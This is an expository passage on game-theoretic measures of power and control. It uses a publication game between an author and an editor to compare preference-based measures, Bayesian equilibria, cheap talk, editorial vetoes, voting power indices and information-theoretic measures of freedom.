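Görlach and Motz leave the choice of admissible preferences to the researcher and call their definition of the admissible set "intentionally vague". De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, objects to this, but Görlach and Motz's first axiom prevents the choice from affecting anyone's score. Their formula uses only the preferences that players in the game actually have. De Luca also describes their approach as requiring integration over a potentially vast space of utility functions, but the formula needs only one substitution for each different set of preferences among the other players.

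The measure still depends arbitrarily on who counts as a player. In the bargaining example with ideal points 1 and 2, add a bystander with no influence and an ideal point of 1.2. If Player 1 had the bystander's preferences, the offer would still be 1.5, so this substitution has a ratio of 0. Averaging it with the earlier 0.5 halves Player 1's power to 0.25, while Player 2's power rises to about 0.56. The first axiom doesn't prevent this, because it covers new hypothetical preferences but not new players.

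The score also depends on what the player wants. If Player 1's ideal point were 1.5, the offer would be the same and Player 1's power would be 1. If the ideal point were 0, Player 1's power would be only 0.25. Yet in each case Player 1 moves first, faces the same opponent and could get the same range of outcomes by wanting something different.

This is an important difference from control as defined earlier, which does not depend on what the agent wants. Görlach and Motz think the dependence on preferences is natural, since traits such as impatience can weaken a negotiator. That is a good reason to consider preferences when predicting how well someone will do in a negotiation, but a weaker reason to say that a proposer with modest wishes has four times the power of one with extreme wishes when both can make the same offers.

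### A standard set of attitudes

De Luca's remedy is to use the same set of admissible preferences in every game. Each player starts with an objective payoff for each outcome, such as an amount of money, and may have any attitude to everyone's payoffs. If *u*ⱼ is player *j*'s objective payoff, player *i* tries to maximise

*v*ᵢ₁*u*₁ + *v*ᵢ₂*u*₂ + … + *v*ᵢₙ*u*ₙ.

The weight *v*ᵢⱼ is positive if *i* wants to help *j*, negative if *i* wants to harm *j*, and 0 if *i* doesn't care. A selfish player puts weight only on their own payoff. Since only the ratios between the weights matter, De Luca scales each player's list of weights to a length of 1. With two players, each player's possible attitudes form a circle. Selfishness is one point, caring only about the other player is a quarter-turn away, and wanting to harm oneself is opposite selfishness.

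To measure a player's power over their own payoff, he compares what they get when everyone is selfish with what they would get if they alone tried to minimise their own payoff. He then divides the difference by the full range that the players could produce together:

ρᵢᵢ = [*E*ᵢ(everyone is selfish) − *E*ᵢ(only *i* wants to harm *i*)] / [*E*ᵢ(everyone wants to help *i*) − *E*ᵢ(everyone wants to harm *i*)].

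Here *E*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected objective payoff. A similar formula measures *i*'s power over another player by reversing *i*'s attitude to that player. Adding a bystander would not affect the score in the way it affects Görlach and Motz's measure, because *i* never takes on another player's preferences.

In the publication game with *c* = 0, we can treat *a* and *e* as the objective payoffs from publication. Reversing a party's attitude then turns a supporter of publication into an opponent, or vice versa. In the scores below, the author's result comes first.

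| Author | Editor | Outcome | Has control | Görlach and Motz | De Luca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | Published | Yes, yes | Undefined | 1, 1 |
| For | Against | Not published | No, yes | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Against | For | Not published | Yes, no | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Against | Against | Not published | No, no | Undefined | 0, 0 |

De Luca's measure matches the yes-or-no definition in all four cases without a special convention. It works even when the two parties agree, because it compares each party with an imaginary party who has the opposite preferences, so no one in the game has to disagree.

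Like Görlach and Motz's measure, it can be negative. De Luca gives a game in which one player chooses up or down while the other simultaneously chooses left or right. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

A selfish first player chooses up, because it always gives them 1 more than down. The second player responds with left, and the first gets 1. If the first player wanted to minimise their own payoff, they would choose down, the second would choose right, and the first would get 2. Their power over their own payoff is (1 − 2)/(3 − 0) = −1/3. De Luca calls this the Self-Harm Paradox.

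A standard set of attitudes excludes preferences that don't concern the players' payoffs, such as an editor's wish to see more articles in verse. It also requires a payoff that exists independently of what a player wants. Money may serve as that payoff in a model of firms, but in the publication game *a* and *e* already describe everything the two parties care about, so an editor who "wants to harm herself" is just an editor with different tastes. De Luca also assumes that players never reach an equilibrium if another one would make one player better off without making anyone worse off. He acknowledges that a different assumption might change the results.

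De Luca traces the question of what would happen if one player acted on another's utility to an earlier work. In *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games*, Grossi and Turrini say that player *i* depends on player *j* for an outcome if *j*'s strategy is the best one for *i*, given what everyone else does. When both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each does what is best for the other. Grossi and Turrini call an outcome reciprocal if the players form one or more closed loops of dependence, counting a player who does what is best for themselves as a trivial loop.

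They prove that an outcome is reciprocal exactly when it would be an equilibrium after some reassignment of the players' strategies. For example, a passer-by offers $100 to whichever of two horsemen owns the slower horse. Neither wants to go fast, so neither moves. Another passer-by suggests that they swap horses. Each then rides his competitor's horse as fast as possible so that his own will lose.

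Dependence in this sense concerns whose interests a strategy serves, and it doesn't show that anyone could have changed the outcome. If an author wants to publish but doesn't submit his article because the editor is hostile, he gets the same result whether the editor's strategy is "reject" or "accept". "Reject" is therefore technically one of the editor's best strategies for the author, so the author depends on the editor for an outcome he dislikes. Grossi and Turrini hold the author's action fixed in this comparison. Görlach and Motz recalculate the equilibrium and find that the author would have submitted if the editor had shared his preferences.

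### Several equilibria

All of these measures depend on which outcome would follow a change in preferences. If a game has several equilibria, the analyst can select one by a rule. Görlach and Motz also allow the analyst to assign a probability to each equilibrium and use the player's expected utility in the formula. If there are finitely many equilibria, the analyst could treat them all as equally likely. The proof of their theorem still works with minor changes to the definitions.

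Sometimes the probabilities of the different equilibria do not affect an agent's power. Under Nash equilibrium, an author and an editor who both want publication might publish the article or end up in the stand-off where the author never submits it. Suppose that publication has a probability of one half whenever both want it. A hostile editor facing a keen author would then lose half as much by adopting his preferences as she would if publication were certain. A local dictator's loss would also halve, so the editor's power would still be 1, as it would for any other probability above 0.

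In other games, the probabilities matter a lot. Görlach and Motz use a model of a married couple in which each partner divides a unit of time between paid work and housework that benefits both. Each cares about their own earnings and the total amount of housework. Suppose the husband's wage is 1, the wife's is very slightly lower, and each partner's utility is their earnings plus 0.6 times the natural logarithm of the total time spent on housework. This small difference in wages is enough that, in equilibrium, the husband does no housework and the wife spends 60% of her time on it. Their formula gives him a power of about 0.69 and her about 0.09.

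If their wages are equal, any division of that housework is an equilibrium. An analyst who expects a social convention to keep the husband in full-time work would still calculate 0.69 and 0.09. One who treats every division as equally likely would calculate about 0.39 for each partner. Both calculations use the same preferences and wages, so the results differ only because the analysts make different assumptions about which equilibrium the partners will reach.

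In the 2023 version of their work, Görlach and Motz doubted that the approach could handle very large sets of equilibria. Their example was the Baron-Ferejohn model, in which legislators bargain over how to divide a fixed amount. Unless the analyst restricts the legislators' strategies, any division can occur in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The analyst could still compute a score for each legislator by assigning probabilities to the divisions, but the score would largely reflect those probabilities.

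## Preferences as random variables in a Bayesian game

So far the author has always known what the editor thinks of his article. Most authors have to guess, so some submit articles that the editor rejects.

If two players don't know each other's preferences, what the first one does may depend on her beliefs about the second's preferences, on her beliefs about the second's beliefs about hers, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory and avoided it by adding a lottery at the start of the game. The lottery draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and each player sees only their own type. The players then know all the rules but, as in a card game, have not seen all of an earlier move. Harsanyi called the result a Bayesian game.

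A type can include a player's resources and beliefs, but in the publication game it consists only of preferences. The author's type is *a* and the editor's is *e*.

Harsanyi described several ways to interpret the lottery. A fixed set of players might each draw their attributes at random, or chance might pick the players from populations of people with different attributes. Reinhard Selten suggested to him that every possible type could be a separate player who chooses a strategy in advance, after which the lottery decides who takes part. With ten possible values of *a* and ten of *e*, Selten's version has twenty players, two of whom take part. The three versions predict the same behaviour, but they give different meanings to "if the editor had wanted something else". In the first version, this means that the same editor would have drawn another type, while in Selten's it means that a different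 player would have been the editor.

Harsanyi also treated a strategy that a player can't use as one that always gives the player an extremely low payoff. This doesn't affect predictions of play, since no player would use such a strategy. But it erases the difference between being unable and being unwilling, on which Braham and Holler based their case against preference-based measures of power. To keep that difference, an analyst should represent inabilities in the game form and use the types only for preferences.

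### Equilibrium when preferences are private

A strategy in a Bayesian game gives a plan for each type the player might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as possible on average, given the other players' strategies and the distribution of their types. In symbols,

E[*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ), *t*) | *t*ᵢ] ≥ E[*u*ᵢ(*r*, *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ), *t*) | *t*ᵢ]

for every player *i*, every type *t*ᵢ and every alternative plan *r*. Here *t* lists everyone's types, and *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ) lists the plans that the other players follow given theirs. Harsanyi's sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, shows that these equilibria correspond exactly to the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery.

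Bayesian Nash equilibria therefore have the same weakness as Nash equilibria in sequential games. The absurd stand-off, in which even a friendly editor would reject any submission and no author submits, is still an equilibrium. Subgame perfection can no longer exclude it, because a subgame must start where the player who moves knows everything that has happened, and the editor doesn't know *a*.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium fixes this by adding beliefs. An equilibrium now consists of each player's strategy and, at each point where a player might move, that player's beliefs about what they haven't seen. Each player must choose optimally at every such point given those beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

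Bayes' rule doesn't apply after an event that the strategies gave a probability of zero, and game theorists disagree about what players may believe then. Battigalli (2026) complains in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that the concept is widely used but has no universally accepted definition. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, illustrate the disagreement with three firms that decide whether to invest. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 1.5, and a firm that stays out earns 0. Firms A and B choose at the same time, and C then sees only B's choice. Suppose that all three invest in equilibrium, but B unexpectedly stays out. Under sequential equilibrium, a strict and popular version of the concept, C must still believe that A invested, so C invests and expects to earn 0.5. Merotto and Wolitzky's more permissive version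 allows C to suspect that some shock kept both A and B from investing. C then stays out if it thinks A probably did too.

This dispute doesn't arise in the publication game. The editor's payoff doesn't depend on *a*, so whatever she believes about the author, she accepts if *e* is above 0 and rejects if it is below.

### Solving the publication game

Let *a* and *e* be independent, with *a* uniform on [0, 1], meaning that every value in that range is equally likely, and *e* uniform on [−1, 1]. Submitting still costs the author *c* = 0.2. Let *p* now be the probability that the editor accepts a submission. She accepts when *e* is above 0, so *p* = 0.5.

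Submitting always lowers an author's payoff by 0.2 and raises it by *a* with probability 0.5. His expected payoff from submitting is 0.5*a* − 0.2, which is positive if *a* is above 0.4. He therefore submits with probability 0.6, and the article appears with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

If the author and editor could see each other's preferences, the article would appear whenever *a* was above 0.2 and *e* was above 0, which has a probability of 0.4. The probability is 0.1 lower when preferences are private, because authors with *a* between 0.2 and 0.4 don't think submitting is worth the risk, even when the editor is friendly. Private preferences also lead to rejections, which never happen when preferences are visible. With a probability of 0.3, a keen author submits to a hostile editor and loses 0.2.

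The author's best reply is a threshold strategy whatever the editor does. For any strategy of hers, *p* is the same for every author, because she doesn't see *a* and her type is independent of it. Submitting gives an author *pa* − *c* and keeping the article gives him 0. If *p* is above 0, the difference between the two rises steadily with *a* and crosses 0 once, so he submits exactly when

*a* > *c*/*p*.

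If *p* = 0, the author loses *c* whenever he submits, so he never does. An author with *a* = *c*/*p* is indifferent, but this happens with probability zero, so the tie-breaking rules that mattered under full information no longer affect the probability of publication.

| Probability of acceptance, *p* | Author's threshold, *c*/*p* | Probability that he submits | Probability of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
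| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

As *p* falls, the threshold rises slowly at first and then quickly. Its slope is −*c*/*p*², so a drop of 0.01 in *p* raises the threshold by about 0.002 when *p* is near 1 and by about 0.03 when *p* is near 0.25. As long as *p* is at least 0.2, the probability of publication is *p*(1 − *c*/*p*) = *p* − *c*.

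The proof requires players' types to be independent. Ohio State University's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* defines a class of games in which players see each other's actions but have private, independent types. Harsanyi's framework also allows correlated types. Suppose that the authors who care most tend to write articles that editors dislike, so that an article by an author with weight *a* is accepted with probability 1 − *a*. The average probability is still 0.5, but an author now submits only if *a*(1 − *a*) is above 0.2, which is true when *a* is between about 0.28 and 0.72. The authors who care most don't submit because they expect rejection.

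With independent types, the earlier proof that caring more can't make a lone agent less likely to bring about X also works for a player in a Bayesian game. Drawing a higher weight doesn't change anyone else's strategy, because nobody else sees the draw. In the earlier example, where a rival could block an overambitious author, she knew his weight *w*, and he got published only if *w* was above 0.2 and at most 0.3. Suppose instead that she knows only that *w* is uniform on [0, 0.4]. If she allows publication, she loses 0.1 a quarter of the time and 1 another quarter of the time, or 0.275 on average. If she blocks it, she loses 0.4, so she allows it, and every author with *w* above 0.2 gets published.

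Keeping his weight secret doesn't always help the author, though. If *w* is uniform on [0, 1], her average loss from allowing publication is 0.71, so she blocks everyone. She would have let an author with *w* = 0.25 publish if she had known his weight, but she blocks him because she can't distinguish him from authors with higher weights.

### When no author submits

Now suppose editors are mostly hostile, with *e* uniform on [−1.8, 0.2]. The probability of acceptance is 0.1. Even the keenest possible author, with *a* = 1, would expect to lose 0.1 by submitting, so no author submits.

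Neither party's actual preferences now affect whether the article appears. The author would have kept the article whatever value of *a* he had drawn. Because he doesn't submit it, an editor with *e* = 0.15, who would publish it, gets the same result as an editor with *e* = −1.5. But if everyone knew that the editor had *e* = 0.15, an author with *a* above 0.2 would submit the article and she would accept it.

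The friendly editor would therefore like to announce her taste, but authors may not believe her. Economists call such costless messages cheap talk. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) describes the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in which an informed sender sends a message to an uninformed receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, messages convey nothing in equilibrium if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, but can be informative if the two players' preferences are partly aligned.

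In the publication game, a hostile editor gets 0 whether she rejects an article or never receives one. She has no reason to lie, so there is an equilibrium in which editors announce their tastes honestly and authors believe them. In another equilibrium, authors ignore all announcements and nobody submits. If reading submissions were even slightly tedious, hostile editors would prefer not to receive them, which would make the honest equilibrium more secure. But if editors liked to boast about how many articles they reject, they would all claim to be friendly, and authors would learn nothing from the claim.

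### Three ways to change a preference

In a Bayesian game, the phrase "if the editor had wanted something else" can mean at least three things, and each defines a different kind of control.

The simplest is to change the editor's realised type and keep every player's strategy fixed, so that she does whatever her strategy prescribes for her new type. Let *e* again be uniform on [−1, 1], and suppose an author with *a* = 0.7 submits to an editor with *e* = −0.5. She rejects his article but would have accepted it if *e* had been 0.5, so she has control through her realised type. If *a* = 0.3 instead, she has no such control, because the author submits nothing. In general, the editor has this kind of control when *a* is above 0.4, and the author has it when *e* is above 0.

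This definition works best for types that had some chance of occurring. In the investment game, firm B has only one possible set of preferences, so the event that B wants to stay out has probability zero. Whether C would have invested in that event depends on what C would then believe, and therefore on which version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium is used.

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, also holds the other players' strategies fixed. He wanted to discuss formally when AI agents disempower people, and defined a player's POWER as the highest expected payoff the player could achieve for each type, averaged over types. The author's POWER in the publication game is 0.09. A player can have high POWER even when the outcome doesn't depend on what the player wants, so POWER isn't quite a measure of control. Stavrianos proves that if the players' payoffs always add up to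 the same constant, their POWER adds up to at least that constant, and to exactly that constant only in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Outside equilibrium, some player is making a mistake. That player can correct it and the others can take advantage of it, so the sum counts the same payoff twice.

One can also change the distribution from which the editor's type is drawn and let everyone adjust. The outcome can then change even though the players' actual preferences stay the same. An editor with *e* = 0.1 publishes an article by an author with *a* = 0.7 if editors' types are uniformly distributed on [−1, 1], but never sees it if they are uniformly distributed on [−1.8, 0.2]. This might be called control through expectations. It belongs to editors as a population, or to whatever gives them their reputation. An individual editor shares in it only to the extent that her conduct affects what authors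 expect.

A change in the distribution of editors' preferences has two effects. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of publication rises from 0.3 to 0.4. More editors accept, which would raise the probability to 0.36 even if authors kept their old threshold of 0.4. The other 0.04 comes from authors with *a* between 0.33 and 0.4, who now submit because they expect a better chance of acceptance. Making authors keener has no comparable second effect, because editors don't adjust to what they expect of authors.

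Finally, one can change preferences that everyone can see, as in the full-information game, where the editor has control whenever *a* is above 0.2. This definition differs from control through the realised type when *a* is between 0.2 and 0.4, because an author in that range submits if he knows the editor is friendly but not if he doesn't know the editor's type.

The game form includes what each player knows, so replacing a secretly hostile editor with an openly friendly one changes the rules as well as the editor's preferences. Comparing an openly hostile editor with an openly friendly one isolates the effect of her preferences. When *p* is 0.1, an author with *a* = 0.7 submits his article to an openly friendly editor but not to an openly hostile one. He also doesn't submit it when he knows nothing about the editor. The outcome therefore depends on her preferences once they are public, and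 making them public would not have been enough to get the article published if she were hostile.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) makes a related distinction between interventions made before the players choose their policies, so that they can adapt their choice, and interventions made after, when they can't. Changing the distribution is an intervention of the earlier kind, and changing a realised type is one of the later kind. Changing a public preference *e* is also of the later kind, because an author who can see *e* already has a strategy that depends on it and can respond to a new value without choosing a new strategy.

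*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends this framework to arbitrarily complex combinations of interventions, which are common in practice. For instance, an editor might tell a friend that she has changed her mind about a controversial subject, while other authors still assume that she hates it.

### Anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "law of anticipated reactions", by which people do what they expect a powerful person to want before that person acts. As Nagel objected, Dahl's definition of power leaves out such influence.

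In the full-information game, the editor's actual taste affects the author's decision because the author anticipates the editor's reaction. With private types, only authors' beliefs about editors have this effect. A comparison of editors' tastes with the number of articles they received would show no relation, since every editor draws on the same pool of wary authors. Editors' tastes still influence submissions, but the influence would appear only in a comparison between journals, or periods, in which authors had different expectations of editors.

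This makes it hard to say who deserves credit or blame for an unsubmitted article. When *p* is 0.1, an editor with *e* = −1.5 gets what she wants because authors expect editors to be hostile. She would have got the same result if she had secretly liked the article, so her own taste doesn't affect the outcome. An editor with *e* = 0.15 loses articles she would have published, for the same reason. Control through the realised type is the better test of an individual editor's responsibility, while control through expectations better explains why a whole field of authors doesn't submit such articles.

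An author who can't tell what an editor wants can guarantee a payoff of 0 by doing nothing. A student doesn't have that option if the professor calls on students in rotation instead of only on volunteers, and has to say something even when unsure of the professor's views.

### Vetoing what a reader hears

The editor in the publication game decides directly whether the article appears. *Cheap Talk and Editorial Control* (Newton, 2014) instead studies editors who can block information. Two senders know the true state, a number between 0 and 1, and each sends a message about it to a reader who doesn't know it. One or both senders can then block messages before they arrive. The reader sees the messages that get through, or notices that something is missing, and chooses an action. She wants the action to match the state, while each sender has a known bias and wants the action to be somewhat higher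 or lower than the state.

Newton compares the most informative equilibria with and without the veto and finds that editorial control never improves communication and often does not harm it. When biases are small, editorial control reduces what the reader learns if and only if the senders have opposite biases and both can veto.

Suppose that only one sender has a veto and that he wants a higher action than the reader does. If a message goes missing, the reader can assume that the state is 0. Blocking would then produce the lowest possible action, so the sender lets every message through. The same assumption deters two veto holders who both want a higher action. But if one wants a higher action and the other a lower one, and the reader can't tell who blocked, no single assumption deters both. If she assumes 0, the sender who wants a lower action will block whenever the state is slightly above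 0, and if she assumes 1, the other will block whenever it is slightly below 1.

Letting the reader see who blocked doesn't solve the problem when there are only two senders, presumably because one of them can send a false message to provoke the other into blocking. Newton constructs an equilibrium in which both senders block whenever the state is within 2*b* of 1, where *b* is the upward bias. With *b* = 0.05, the reader learns the exact state when it is below 0.9, and otherwise learns only that it is between 0.9 and 1. But if the senders can block only their own messages, she can still learn everything.

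Adding senders can help but not hurt if the reader can see who blocks, and can hurt but not help if she can't. With three or more identifiable senders, she can believe whatever the majority reports and, if one sender blocks alone, assume whatever is worst for that sender. Newton mentions Wikipedia as a case of partial anonymity, since editors' IP addresses have exposed changes made from congressional computers to the biographies of members of the US Congress.

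A lone veto holder with a small bias can block any message, but his preferences do not affect the outcome in the fully informative equilibrium. The reader chooses the action that matches the state, and she would choose the same action if his bias were slightly larger or smaller. With two opposed veto holders, the upward bias does affect the outcome. When the state is in the blocked range, the reader chooses the midpoint of that range, 1 − *b*, so her action changes with *b*.

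Newton assumes that senders observe the state perfectly, and he accepts that honest disagreement about the facts could be another reason to block a message. His results also depend on the senders reporting at the same time, since full revelation is impossible in a related model where they report in turn. *Communication with Multiple Senders* gives another reason for caution about models of full revelation by several senders. When the conflict between senders and receiver is moderate, even an arbitrarily small probability of states in which they disagree makes communication collapse completely, and the receiver can't fully learn the state however many senders there are.

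## Averaging control over a distribution of preferences

When preferences are private, everyone may be uncertain whether a particular editor controls a particular article. One can still ask how much control she has on average, before anyone's type is drawn, but the answer depends on which quantity is averaged.

In the Bayesian game with *a* uniform on [0, 1] and *e* uniform on [−1, 1], the author submits when *a* is above 0.4, which happens with probability 0.6. The editor accepts with probability 0.5, so the article appears with probability 0.3. The four measures below keep both parties' strategies fixed, so the author's threshold stays at 0.4 even when the analyst imagines a different editor.

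### Four averages

One natural measure is the probability of being pivotal. The author is pivotal when the editor would accept, which has probability 0.5. The editor is pivotal when the author submits, which has probability 0.6. These probabilities add up to 1.1. The sum can exceed 1 because both parties are pivotal whenever the article appears. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, warn against reading such a sum as a group's total influence.

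Being pivotal requires only that some other type would have made a difference, however rare that type is. A second approach is to redraw the party's type at random and see whether the outcome changes. For the author, this requires a friendly editor and two values of *a* on opposite sides of 0.4:

0.5 × (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.24.

For the editor, it requires a submission and two values of *e* on opposite sides of 0:

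0.6 × (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30.

So if another randomly chosen author had been in his place, the result would have been different 24% of the time.

An analyst can also ask how well one party's type predicts the outcome. Let the outcome be 1 if the article appears and 0 if it doesn't. Its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Someone who knows nothing about either party predicts 0.3. Someone who knows only the author's type predicts 0.5 if he submits and 0 if he doesn't, and the variance of these predictions is

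0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.06.

The author's type alone therefore explains 0.06/0.21 = 0.286 of the variance. Predictions based on the editor's type are either 0.6 or 0 and have a variance of 0.09, so the editor's type alone explains 0.09/0.21 = 0.429. The remaining 0.286 is interaction, which can't be attributed to either party alone because a keen author makes a difference only with a friendly editor, and vice versa.

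Mutual information measures the same kind of predictive value in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of an event with probability *q* is

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

The entropy *H* is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Before anyone's type is known, the uncertainty about publication is *H*(0.3) = 0.881 bits. If the author submits, publication has probability 0.5, and if he doesn't, it is certain not to happen. Knowing his type therefore leaves 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 bits of uncertainty on average and removes 0.281. Knowing the editor's type leaves 0.5 × *H*(0.6) = 0.485 bits on average and removes 0.396.

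| Measure | Author | Editor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being pivotal | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability that redrawing the type changes the outcome | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Share of variance explained by the type alone | 0.286 | 0.429 |
| Mutual information between type and outcome, in bits | 0.281 | 0.396 |

All four measures rank the editor above the author, but their values can differ sharply. Suppose that 99% of authors are keen enough to submit. The author is still pivotal whenever the editor is friendly, which is half the time. The other three measures all fall to about 0.01 for him, because he is so rarely reluctant. The pivot probability measures how often an author could change the outcome by wanting something else, while the other three also depend on how often authors do want something else.

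The measures disagree in a different way when two people each choose between two cafés, independently and with even odds. Each person is always pivotal, because switching cafés would change whether they meet, and redrawing one person's taste changes the result half the time. But one person's taste affects the result only through its interaction with the other's, so knowing it alone doesn't help predict whether they will meet. The explained variance and the mutual information are therefore both 0.

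### How voting indices arise

The standard indices of voting power are pivot probabilities under particular assumptions about preferences. On a board of three that decides by majority, a member is pivotal when the other two disagree. If each member favours a motion with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the other two disagree in two of the four equally likely combinations of their votes, so each member's pivot probability is 1/2. This probability is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, which Lionel Penrose proposed in essence in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965.

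Now suppose that some motions are more popular than others. Let *p* be the probability that any given member favours the motion, the same for all three, and let *p* itself be uniform on [0, 1]. For a given *p*, the other two disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the average pivot probability is

∫₀¹ 2*p*(1 − *p*) d*p* = 1/3.

This is the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a member completes a majority when members join in random order. On this board, the second member to join always completes the majority, and each member joins second in a third of the orders. One member's support for the motion is now evidence that it is popular, so the members tend to agree and the pivot probability is lower than 1/2.

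The assumptions matter more when the members' positions differ. Take the game where *a* needs the support of either *b* or *c*. If each member independently votes yes with probability 1/2, *a* is pivotal with probability 3/4, and *b* and *c* with probability 1/4 each. If the members instead share a probability *p* of voting yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the figures are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Görlach and Motz prove a general version of this connection for weighted voting, in which a motion passes if its supporters' combined weight reaches a quota. Their measure of power is based on replacing one player's preferences with another's, and they average it over a distribution of preference profiles. With their convention for unanimous votes, the average is the probability that a player is pivotal. Different distributions produce the Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices.

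Felsenthal and Machover doubt that the two indices measure the same thing. In their view, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure concerns a voter's influence over whether a bill passes, and it needs only a probability model of how people vote. The Shapley-Shubik index concerns a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. They also regard the probabilistic accounts of that index as mere representations of it. The calculation above is correct either way, but it is a poor argument for the Shapley-Shubik index unless there is reason to think that a common *p* describes the voters.

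Averaging also works for procedures with no natural voting index. In the earlier example of an agenda setter who needs four votes out of five, Napel and Widgrén draw all the ideal points uniformly from [0, 1] and average the effects of small shifts in them. The setter's average power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. A voter has a power of 2 when pivotal, but is pivotal only 7.5% of the time.

Görlach and Motz compare three sets of rules under which a committee sends a bill to three legislators. If the committee must send a bill and the legislators can amend it freely, the committee's average power is 0, because the result is always what the middle legislator wants. If the committee can withhold the bill, its power is 0.24, the same as each legislator's. If it can also prevent amendments, so that the legislators can only accept or reject the bill, its power is 0.64 and each legislator's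 is 0.11. In this last case the committee always offers a bill, and being able to withhold it adds nothing. Averaging over preferences lets us attribute these differences to the rules.

### Information as a measure of control

Voters often influence one another or share interests, which the classical indices don't account for. *Voting power* (Diskin and Koppel, 2010) uses information theory to extend the measurement of power to such voters. A voter's "control" is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains when everyone else has voted, while the voter's "informativeness" is the average uncertainty that disappears when only that voter has voted. According to the paper, this distinction resolves several well-known paradoxes.

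In the publication game, the author's informativeness is the 0.281 bits in the table. His control in Diskin and Koppel's sense is 0.485 bits, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the editor's type is known. The editor's control is 0.6 bits. One party's control and the other's informativeness always add up to the full 0.881 bits, because the author's type determines whatever the editor's type doesn't. In the café example, each person has 1 bit of control and 0 bits of informativeness.

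Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, arrives at mutual information by a different argument. He imagines a policy maker who has to choose between institutions without knowing anyone's utilities. She knows the game form and how likely the players are to use each strategy, a combination he calls a process. He asks how she should rank processes if she cares both about what happens to people and about how much say they have in it.

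Several of his axioms are standard. Her ranking must be complete and consistent, similar processes must rank similarly, and she must treat pure lotteries over outcomes as an expected-utility maximiser would. Two others do most of the work:

- **Strategy independence.** Suppose she learns that chance, and not the player, made some choice. The resulting change in value must not depend on which other choices the players make for themselves. If she finds out that genes determine whether people eat bitter vegetables, her regret about this can't depend on whether genes also determine whether they smoke.
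- **Subprocess monotonicity.** Replacing one part of a process with a better part improves the whole, provided that the part's outcomes don't also occur elsewhere in the process. Without this proviso, a policy maker who dislikes smoking would have to approve of replacing a choice between smoking and not smoking with a "choice" between not smoking and not smoking.

Rommeswinkel proves that these axioms hold exactly when the policy maker ranks processes by a sum over the players. Each player contributes the expected value of their outcomes, as the policy maker judges them, plus the mutual information between their strategies and their outcomes. He interprets this mutual information as freedom. For a player with perfect control, it equals the entropy of the player's outcomes, which Patrick Suppes suggested as a measure of freedom in 1996.

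His example is a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A black passenger can walk to work or wait for the bus. The driver may pass her by or let her on, and if she gets on, he tells her to give up her seat to a white passenger. If she refuses, he can obey the law and let her sit, or he can call the police. Very few passengers refused, because the consequences were severe. A measure based on how often people use their options reflects this, while counting the passenger's options would suggest that she was fairly free, since Rosa Parks could and did refuse.

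That is a sensible result for Montgomery, but frequencies don't show why people rarely choose an option. Someone may punish them for choosing it, or they may not want it. If 99% of authors submit because they love seeing their work in print, the measure assigns them almost no freedom over publication, even though nobody is stopping the other 1% from declining to submit.

Rommeswinkel's measure uses strategies, whereas this section has used preferences. The mutual information is the same in the publication game, because the author's type affects the outcome only through what he does. How the outcomes are described matters more. If rejection and non-submission count as different outcomes for the author, his score rises from 0.281 to 0.971 bits, because he completely controls whether he submits. In the longer version of his work, Rommeswinkel applies the measure to taxation and uses preferences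 directly. Freedom there is the degree to which people's preferences determine how much they work and consume. Random shocks and differences in ability reduce it.

### The strategic power index

The index that Napel and Widgrén wanted to replace is the strategic power index, which Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed in 1999 for games where players move in sequence. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2002), in *The Strategic Power Index*, set it out as follows. Draw every player's ideal point and the status quo at random, find the equilibrium outcome, and measure its distance from player *i*'s ideal point. Let Δᵢ be the average distance over all draws. Let Δ_d be the same average for a dummy player, an outside observer whose ideal point varies over the same range but who has no say. The index is

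Ψᵢ = (Δ_d − Δᵢ)/Δ_d.

A player who always gets exactly what they want scores 1, and a player who does no better than the observer scores 0.

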